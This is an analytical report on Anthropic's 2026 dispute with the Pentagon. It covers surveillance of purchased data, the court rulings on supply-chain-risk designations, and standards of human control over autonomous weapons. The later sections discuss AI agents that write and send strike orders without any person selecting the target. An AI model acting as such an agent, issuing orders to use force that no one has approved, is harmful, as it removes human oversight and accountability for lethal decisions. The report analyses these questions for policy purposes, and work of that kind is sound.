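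Anthropic seems to have drawn its line according to how the government obtained the data, not how sensitive it was. The company accepted the analysis of FISA material, which can include the text of Americans' private emails, often more intimate than a list of places someone has visited. But under FISA the government has to choose each target individually and follow procedures that a court has reviewed, while no court reviews the purchase of data about a whole city. The ACLU and CDT, which support the company, say this raises important questions about how it defines mass surveillance.

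Sean Parnell could have been sincere when he denied that the Pentagon had any interest in mass domestic surveillance, if the department meant to search the data for foreigners. The ACLU and CDT say the agencies reason this way: they buy huge datasets that mix foreigners' and Americans' records, say they want the foreigners' records, and treat collecting the Americans' records as unintentional. Under the definition above, ranking everyone in such a dataset would be mass surveillance of the Americans in it, whatever the purpose.

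The Pentagon also had a practical reason to refuse. Phone records don't list the owner's nationality, so a ban on using Americans' data could keep analysts from using foreigners' records in the same dataset. However, the Defense Intelligence Agency already stores location points inside the United States in a separate database. This sorts phones by location rather than citizenship, but both this practice and OpenAI's amended contract suggest that a fairly strict limit is workable.

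After the talks failed, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long opposed warrantless surveillance, wrote to Amodei and the heads of three rival companies. He asked whether they prohibit government customers from using their products to analyse commercial data such as location and browsing records. According to Bang and Gallagher, he wrote that the dispute seemed to be about practices that "may be technically legal" but violate privacy or threaten human rights. He also named the Internal Revenue Service, the FBI and Customs and Border Protection as buyers of such data, so the answers would matter outside the Pentagon too.

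By May the government seemed ready to accept terms in one contract that it had refused in February. An agreement for the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Mythos model was close to final and reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data. It also left out the phrase "any lawful use", and the White House wanted to use it as a template for other companies, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report.

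Taken literally, the clause would be stricter than what Anthropic had asked for. It would stop the NSA from using the model on any intercepted message to or from an American, a use the company had been willing to allow. The actual wording is probably narrower, or the clause may suit a model that the NSA uses mainly to find weaknesses in software.

### The case for analysis, and the civil-liberties reply

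The best argument for analysing everyone's records is that an agency often doesn't know whom it is looking for. Suppose several foreign agents in a port city carry phones that they switch on only near the naval base. Analysts have no names to search for, so they can find the pattern only by analysing the records of all the phones. Officials can also argue that the data is already on sale and that a foreign intelligence service may be able to buy it too. Government task forces have warned for decades that US intelligence would fall behind if it didn't use open sources.

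The results would still need careful handling because most of the people a model flagged would be innocent, as with a filter on a whole population's phone calls. Quickly checking these people against visa records might do them little harm, but investigating each of them would do a lot of harm.

The government's published evidence of success concerns Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports officials' claim that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the main intelligence summary for the White House, relies on Section 702. ODNI adds that a search can end an investigation by showing that an American who shares a name and some travel patterns with a terrorist is someone else. These are good reasons to keep collecting from foreign targets, but they don't show that ranking Americans by purchased data would work.

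Supporters also point to existing oversight. The Justice Department reviews every term about an American that the NSA approves for searching message content, and the agencies must report to the surveillance court and Congress every breach they identify. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that no warrant is necessary to read what the government already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax return from the tax authority. It says the surveillance court has held four times that an FBI search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, put the bureau's compliance with the search rules at over 99%, and the Justice Department's inspector general found 98.6% for the year to April 2025.

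Those percentages cover only the searches the FBI recorded. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts narrow results to one American's messages without the approval, written justification and records the law requires. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarises press reports that the court considered this a search of that person. The court still allowed another year of collection. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but by late October it had not. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing.

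The ruling probably matters for language models too. The agencies must record each term that identifies an American when they use it to search Section 702 material. But an analyst could ask a model to summarise what the man at the mill has discussed with his relatives abroad. That request doesn't contain the cousin's name, yet the answer could be mostly about him. If the agencies counted only the names that analysts type, the official number of searches could fall while software read more Americans' messages. The court's reported reasoning suggests that the results should count too, though nobody outside the government can confirm this until the ruling is public.

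The argument from oversight is much weaker for purchased data, because no court approves the purchase or the search, and the annual count of searches excludes searches of this data. The advocacy groups want Congress to require a warrant or other court order for searches of Americans' messages and to close what they call the data broker loophole. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. But if Congress adopted only the warrant requirement for Section 702, agencies could still buy the location and browsing records that Anthropic had refused to analyse.

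## Whether a supplier's refusal is a security risk: the court cases

Anthropic was free to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon could stop buying Claude in response. The government went further and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, winning in California in August 2026 and losing in Washington in September. The outcomes differed largely because Congress had worded the two laws differently.

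### The orders of February and March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Anthropic's deadline, President Trump used a Truth Social post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Department of War, had six months to stop.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted his own order on X a little over an hour later, directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. Under this order, a firm that repaired radars for the Pentagon and used Claude to answer emails from its civilian customers would have had to give up either Claude or its military work. A contributor to Just Security wrote that Hegseth's statements went far beyond his legal authority, and the government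 later conceded in court that no statute supported the ban on all business with Anthropic.

The formal designations followed on 3 March. One excluded Anthropic from procurements for national security systems, such as those that run weapons or support intelligence work. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls this designation unprecedented. The other led to Claude's removal from the department's systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. According to its appeal brief, Anthropic received the determination behind this second designation on 19 March, ten days after it went to court.

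Civilian agencies had already begun to comply with Trump's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP".

Before the deadline, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which, as Dario Amodei pointed out, would have treated Claude as essential rather than dangerous. The two threats are not quite contradictory, since a military has most to fear from an unreliable supplier when it badly needs the product. But together they make sense only if the government is worried about the supplier's open restrictions, which it might sensibly try to force the supplier to remove. If it suspected secret sabotage, it would hardly order the supplier to build a new version.

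### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress wrote the older law, Section 3252 of Title 10, after becoming concerned in 2010 that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attacks on its networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The newer law, Section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* sets out the steps that law requires.

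| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What an agency may protect | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
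| Main safeguards | A written finding that nothing less intrusive would work, with an explanation to Congress | A joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs, with notice to the supplier unless the matter is urgent |
| Result of Anthropic's challenge | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

If a hostile company hid code in a radar so that it missed one type of aircraft, both laws would cover it. A friendly company might instead openly build a radar that will not guide missiles, because its founders object to missiles. Section 3252 fits that case poorly, since the company is not an adversary and has hidden nothing. Under the 2018 act, "any person" plainly includes the company, so the case depends on whether building in the limit counts as manipulating the product. Anthropic's position was much closer to the second company's.

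### Judge Lin's judgment

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the challenge to Section 3252 and to the two social media orders, and blocked all three in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

Her main ground was the First Amendment, which bars officials from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

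The officials' own words were the strongest evidence against them. In his order, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance". Emil Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen.

The government answered that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It pointed out that Dario Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only when his company rejected their terms. Lin replied that the department had worked under the same limits for two years, and that the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

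Timing alone doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because Amodei's public statement of 26 February was also his refusal. The breadth of the orders is better evidence, because a fear that Claude might fail in a weapon doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using it.

Courts usually allow the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this rule did not apply because the orders reached far beyond the government's own contracts, but she would have ruled the same way if it had applied. At the hearing in July, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the government's lawyer declined to say yes or no.

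Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government generally has to give notice and a chance to reply before it takes away a legal right, unless there is an emergency. Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work, and the official label damaged its reputation. Given a chance to reply, the company could quickly have corrected the department's belief that Anthropic could interfere with an installed copy of Claude. The claim of an emergency was also hard to reconcile with Michael's email to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, in which he wrote that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

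Lin concluded that Section 3252 covers covert attacks, not open disagreements over contract terms. The government argued that a supplier this hostile might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. She found nothing to support that prediction and called the government's reading "breathtakingly broad", since it would let a Secretary exclude any supplier he considered too difficult to trust.

The government had a practical reason to want a formal exclusion. Claude reached the military through other companies' products, so declining to renew Anthropic's own contract would not have removed it. Lin answered that Michael never gave this reason in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. This is a good answer to the case the department made, but the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions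 of Claude. A better-prepared department could therefore have argued the point more strongly.

The department had also skipped required steps. It had to explain to Congress what less intrusive measures it had considered, but its six identical letters to congressional committees did not do so. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract. He said that reorganisations had moved this work to his office. Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless, because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

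Finally, Lin found the decision arbitrary. Hegseth announced it on a Friday, and Michael wrote the reasons the following Monday. During the case, the government changed its main reason from the risk that the supplier might interfere during an operation to the risk that it might secretly alter a future model. Lin inferred that officials had written the justification to fit a decision they had already made.

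Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its technology. Lin held that the company had cited the procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She therefore left open whether a president could give a similar order for a legitimate reason and by a fair process. She also ruled for agencies that had done nothing to carry out the order and, on one claim, for some that had taken only interim measures.

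The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) criticised her ruling. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, said that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. The institute argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it intends no sabotage. The argument fairly describes a commander's problem, but it is weak under a law that requires an adversary. It is much stronger under the 2018 act.

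### The D.C. Circuit's judgment

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under the 2018 act. In April, three of its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The dispute began when Anthropic refused the department's terms, according to the order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

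The D.C. Circuit issued the final judgment, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so that the act would cover only hostile conduct. Katsas disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic manipulates Claude in the plain sense of the word when it deliberately trains it to refuse some tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling such manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does to its product, regardless of its motive.

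The wording of the act partly supports both sides. Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the specific words before it, which favours Anthropic. But "extract data", also in the list, need not be malicious, and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. The act also says "any person" rather than "adversary", which favours Katsas. His reading is reasonable, but it makes the definition very wide, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

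The majority then asked whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and gave him considerable deference. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's actions. For the majority, it was enough that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security tasks that the department thought its contract allowed.

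That test is much easier for the government to meet than the one Lin applied. She looked for a reason to believe that Anthropic would commit sabotage and found none. Katsas required only a reasonable fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse, and the company openly says it trains Claude to refuse some things. The judges had shown in May that they were reluctant to second-guess the Secretary on this. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, though that description applies equally to the models replacing it.

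The court also accepted Hegseth's findings that the matter was urgent and that no less intrusive measure would do, and it treated procedural error as harmless. Urgency seems the least convincing of these conclusions. The department banned contractors from using Claude on department work while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, a contradiction Anthropic pointed out to the court. The government can fairly reply that removing Claude from military systems overnight during a war would have been riskier than a planned withdrawal. Still, if the department could take up to six months to remove Claude, it probably had a few weeks to hear from Anthropic.

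Katsas and Rao also rejected the retaliation claim. The two judgments are hardest to reconcile on this point, because the same officials made both designations on the same day. The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin was reviewing a ban across the whole government and a boycott of Anthropic by every military contractor, and she relied heavily on their breadth. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain. Anthropic's refusal could explain that narrower measure even if the company had never criticised anyone in public.

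The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because Section 3252 requires an adversary and the 2018 act does not. This difference reconciles the two readings of the statutes but does less to reconcile the constitutional rulings, because the Constitution protects Anthropic's speech equally under either law.

Henderson would have held that Anthropic did not meet the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. (The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that it did, but that was the majority's view, so the summary probably omits a "not".) At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness. Under her reading, the friendly radar company in the earlier example could lose its contract but could not be a supply-chain risk. This would keep the act close to its title, which concerns supply-chain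 security, but the department could not use the designation against a well-meaning supplier whose product fails when soldiers need it.

The vote did not follow party lines exactly. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

### The restrictions still in force

The government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of Pentagon work, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observe. The rulings left the measures in this position in late November 2026:

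| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Not in force; Lin blocked it in March and ruled against agencies that had carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic | Not in force; the government concedes it had no legal basis |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Not in force; Lin held it unlawful |
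| Designation under the 2018 act | In force; it covers the department's systems and contractors' work for the department |

The radar repair firm may therefore use Claude to answer its civilian customers, but not to write software that it delivers to the Pentagon. A case is harder to decide if, for example, an engineer used Claude a year ago to draft a small part of a program that the firm now sells to several customers, including the military. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" about products containing Anthropic-assisted work.

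In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, one of those associations, called the September ruling troubling because it widens the conduct that can make a supplier a risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA represents technology companies, which have an obvious interest in a narrow rule. But the uncertainty is real, since a contractor now has to consider whether the government might get into a dispute with the developer of any model the contractor builds into a product.

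On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government responded on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. His forecast may be too confident, because three cases are a small sample and appeals courts grant very few such requests. The September judgment stands until the court acts.

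The outcome of the California case could also change. The government appealed Lin's March injunction on 2 April, but both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the decision in Washington. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August judgment.

### What a supplier's limits can now cost

Neither court disputed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stopped agencies from enforcing the three measures, but Lin made clear that the department did not have to use Claude and could switch to other developers by lawful means. Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove its limits. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge has decided whether the government could force a developer to retrain a model.

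The courts disagree on whether a supplier's limits can count as a security risk. Lin read Section 3252 to mean that a developer that openly refuses a use can lose the contract, but doesn't become a threat to national security by refusing. The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 act to mean that the same refusal can also shut the developer out of the work that every other contractor does for the department. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The surviving designation is narrower and should cost less, but a smaller company that sold mainly to military contractors might go out of business.

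The September ruling could also affect how developers build their limits. Katsas relied on Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude. A company that only wrote a limit into its contract, and trained the model to do whatever the customer asked, would be harder to accuse of manipulating the product. Developers therefore have a new legal reason to prefer limits that they cannot enforce. The filters that OpenAI says it runs for the department would seem to meet the court's definition at least as easily as Claude's training did. OpenAI is safe for now because the department accepted those filters, but it could lose that protection if the two had a dispute.

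The government can answer that meeting the definition is only the first step. The head of an agency must still find that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary, and that nothing less intrusive would work. Those conditions would protect a supplier if judges examined the findings closely, but in Anthropic's case the majority largely deferred to Hegseth. Congress could narrow the 2018 act by replacing "any person" with "an adversary", the term it used in Section 3252. The Pentagon could still drop a supplier whose limits it disliked, but it would need evidence of hostile intent before using the act to ban that supplier's products from other companies' work.

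## What human control over force means

During their dispute, the Pentagon and Anthropic both said that people should stay in control of force. That can mean that an officer approves every target, that a supervisor can stop the weapon, or only that a commander thought carefully before launching it. A weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Four standards

A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves the target, and on the loop if the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while the person watches and can stop it. If the operator falls asleep, the first kind of weapon does nothing, but the second keeps selecting and attacking targets.

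Militaries put people on the loop mainly when approval would be too slow. If 20 drones reach a port within a minute, an operator who must approve each shot has three seconds per drone. An automatic gun can fire at all of them while she watches for mistakes. But her supervision helps only if she can spot a mistake and react before the gun fires, which is doubtful at that speed.

Neither term covers how well the person understands what she is approving or watching. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, began to promote "meaningful human control" in 2013 to address this. In its view, someone who presses a button because a computer told her to does not meaningfully control the weapon. The organisation asks for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the weapon and the place of the attack, enough time to judge and intervene, and a person who answers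 for the result.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, developed the idea into limits on what the weapon may do. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Limits like these are easier to check than an officer's state of mind. For example, an inspector can find out whether a drone switches itself off after 20 minutes.

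The United States uses a fourth standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

| Standard | What it requires | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the loop | Approval of the target before the attack | The weapon does not attack |
| Person on the loop | A supervisor who can stop the weapon | The weapon attacks |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | A design that lets people exercise judgment suited to the weapon and the situation | Depends on the weapon |
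| Meaningful human control | A predictable weapon, an informed user, limits on its task, time to intervene | The weapon may attack within those limits |

### Directive 3000.09

The US standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and it is classed as operator-supervised if an operator can step in and stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the semi-autonomous class with a person in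 the loop and the operator-supervised class with a person on the loop.

Weapons in all these classes must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment "over the use of force", which covers more than the decision to fire a single shot. Suppose a commander knows that enemy rocket launchers are hiding in an empty valley, and sends a drone to attack any launcher it finds there in the next hour. He has judged the place, the time, the type of target and the risk to civilians. Reviewers could call that judgment appropriate, although nobody approved the attack on each launcher. The Brennan Center also thinks that broader human decisions about where and how to use a weapon may satisfy the standard. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's surroundings.

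The directive bans no weapons, Breaking Defense reported from a briefing on the 2023 text, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief, even inside the Pentagon, that it does. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. The port's automatic gun would probably need neither review, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against incoming missiles or drones. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for "urgent military need".

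Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive's phrase about judgment is vague, but other parts are more specific. The department must test weapons against an enemy that adapts and give operators controls they can understand. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area must break off or request new instructions. These rules resemble the ICRC's limits, except that the commander sets the time and area and no treaty restricts that choice.

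Such safeguards need staff to apply them, and the Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon halved the staff of the office that oversees much of the testing. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey was about a separate set of guidelines, but the directive also calls for monitoring.

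On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date.

The memorandum gives some idea of the direction by defining "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop has that ability, so the definition doesn't require anyone to approve a target first.

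The Pentagon went further in new targeting doctrine, which it approved in April without telling the public, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says a human is in the loop today, but it describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", while warning of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine and the Pentagon's statement may both be true, since the doctrine is partly about the future, but someone still has to decide which decisions count as critical.

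Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, as long as people are confident it will deliver violence only where they intend (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Confidence in a system is a different safeguard from approval of a target, and it depends much more on testing.

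### Three hard cases

Suppose software compiles a list of 200 targets and an officer has two hours to approve it, or 36 seconds per target. The software is decision support, because nothing happens until she approves the list. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to the software. It may apply to the missiles fired at those targets, but only as semi-autonomous weapons, because she has formally selected every target.

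She is in the loop, but whether she has meaningful control depends on what she can learn in 36 seconds. That may be enough time to check for recent changes at a radar site that analysts vetted last month. If the entries are people whom a program scored from their phone records, she can do little more than confirm that each has a high score. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) cites reports of such minimal checks on Lavender, an Israeli system that scores individuals. In practice, the people who chose the scoring criteria, the length of the list and the deadline control the outcome more than she does.

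The second case is a drone, which is clearly a weapon. An operator picks out a lorry on her screen and launches the drone at it, but jamming cuts the link halfway. If the drone keeps homing in on that lorry, it is still semi-autonomous, because the directive expressly includes "fire and forget" weapons in that class. If it loses the lorry and attacks another of the same model, it has selected a target itself, because the directive does not count a type of vehicle as a specific target group, though it does count a particular formation of tanks.

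Real drones fall on both sides of this line, and it can be hard to tell which side a drone is on. Just Security describes a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025 in which operators chose the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. Some analysts think that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya found and attacked retreating forces with no link to an operator, though its maker disputes this. The directive also leaves some cases unclear. In one of Just Security's examples, a commander sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks, which scatters before they arrive, and it is uncertain whether the swarm may then attack the tanks one by one.

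The operator chose the lorry but had no control over what happened afterwards. If a school bus stops beside it, nobody can call off the drone. An artillery shell cannot be called off either, but it usually lands within a minute or two, while a drone might fly for half an hour. The time between the judgment and the impact therefore matters more than the lost link.

In the third case, a software agent reads the reports on the flour mill, concludes that a certain lorry is carrying drones, and writes and sends a strike order. The agent has no warhead and looks like office software, but soldiers treat an order differently from advice. An aircrew receiving the order will probably assume that someone with authority has already weighed the strike. They remain in the loop if they can check the target and refuse, though they may be the first people to consider whether the strike should happen.

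If the order goes straight to an uncrewed drone that carries it out, no person has selected the lorry. The agent and the drone together then fit the directive's description of an autonomous weapon, even if the drone alone would count as semi-autonomous. Just Security concludes that it isn't clear which of the Pentagon's categories such agents belong in. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the agent under review, but perhaps also map servers and translation tools. A narrower rule might cover only software that can issue an order or release a weapon without a person's confirmation.

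Whoever gave an AI agent permission to send orders controls it, at least on paper. The June memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so an agent cannot hold a place in it, and an order that no individual approved would have no proper author. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said publicly in June that the department was building a network of AI agents that keeps human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". He did not say whether those agents may send orders.

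### What the law of war asks of a commander

The law of war places duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, but it has no rule about keeping a human "in the loop". These duties appear mainly in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The first duty is distinction, which means a commander may attack only fighters and military objectives. The mill is therefore a lawful target only while the enemy uses it, or intends to use it, for military purposes. Under the rule of proportionality, she must not attack if she expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. She must also take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce the harm,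 and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Software can help a great deal in distinguishing lawful targets from unlawful ones when the target is an easily recognized object, such as a warship or a radar. It is less reliable when the distinction depends on what people are doing, such as whether a man with a rifle is surrendering.

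Proportionality is different because a program cannot judge it from a casualty estimate alone. The program may estimate that eight civilians are in the mill, but whether eight deaths would be excessive depends on how much destroying the mill would protect the port, and the law sets no ratio between civilian deaths and military advantage. A programmer could set one, such as no more than three civilians for each drone launcher, but she would be making the commander's judgment in advance for every attack, without knowing the facts of any of them. Under existing US doctrine, a numerical process alone cannot settle the question.

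A machine's assessment can inform the commander's judgment but cannot replace it. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, which may well include a program's estimate. As tools improve, ignoring them could count as failing to take precautions. A contributor to Just Security proposes AI that models how an attack on a power grid would affect hospitals, and no-strike lists that update automatically.

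It remains unclear how early the commander can make the judgment. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual holds that the rules bind people, not weapons. On that view, a commander can comply by activating an autonomous weapon only where she reasonably expects its attacks to be lawful. This is sensible if the weapon operates for an hour in an empty valley, but it suits a town poorly, because a target there can stop being lawful within minutes. The ICRC argues that the rules are hard to follow because such a weapon's effects are hard to predict and limit, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The ICRC's limits on area and duration would keep the commander's judgment close enough in time to the attack for the facts to stay roughly the same.

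### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers object that even a lawful autonomous weapon could kill someone wrongly and leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias made the general argument in 2004, about all machines that learn:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if the person could predict and control it.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning while in use.
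3. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible, and the machine cannot take their place.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to war in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*:

1. To fight a war justly, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the military that the machine might attack the wrong targets, because the military then accepted the risk.
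3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders did not determine which targets the machine chose.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

Matthias's second premise does not fit today's deployed language models very well, since their weights don't change with use. But the premise doesn't really depend on learning, because a fixed model can also give an answer that nobody expected in an unfamiliar situation.

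Sparrow's first premise is too strict. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he is responsible because he could foresee that kind of harm. A commander who releases an unreliable weapon over a town is responsible for the same reason. This also undermines Sparrow's third premise, because the commander chose the place, the time and the weapon, and could have chosen not to launch.

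This reply works best when the commander was reckless. If she used a well-tested weapon as instructed, and it hit an ambulance because of a fault no test had found, then perhaps nobody is to blame. But the same can happen when a bomb's steering fin fails, and few people conclude that using bombs is always wrong. Sparrow could answer that fin failures are rare accidents, while an autonomous weapon makes unforeseen choices as part of its normal operation. His argument is much stronger against unpredictable weapons than against autonomous weapons in general.

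Under international law, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and owes compensation for violations, even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. If the strike in Minab broke the law of war, the United States is responsible for it whether the error came from an officer, a database or a program. The June memorandum also keeps commanders and heads of agencies accountable for the use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this places accountability inside the military rather than with outside regulators.

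But legal responsibility does not guarantee that anyone will be held to account. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so an officer who honestly trusted a faulty system may have committed none. The Soufan Center adds that there is no hard mechanism for enforcing the law of war on autonomous weapons. Victims could be left with a claim against a state that refuses to pay. Governments could close this gap in enforcement, but Sparrow's argument was that even a perfect court could not fairly blame anyone.

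Sparrow's argument applies only loosely to decision support, because an officer chose the target. She can probably say that she did not know the target was wrong and had good reason to trust the software. The Soufan Center calls criminal liability legally ambiguous when operators simply approve what an AI system recommends. Everyone involved then has a partial excuse. The officer relied on the list, the analyst relied on the database, the integrator never owned the data, and the developer never saw the prompt. A military can reduce this problem by making a named person responsible for verifying each target and giving that person enough time to do it. In the case of the 36-second deadline, the commander who imposed it arguably deserves most of the blame.

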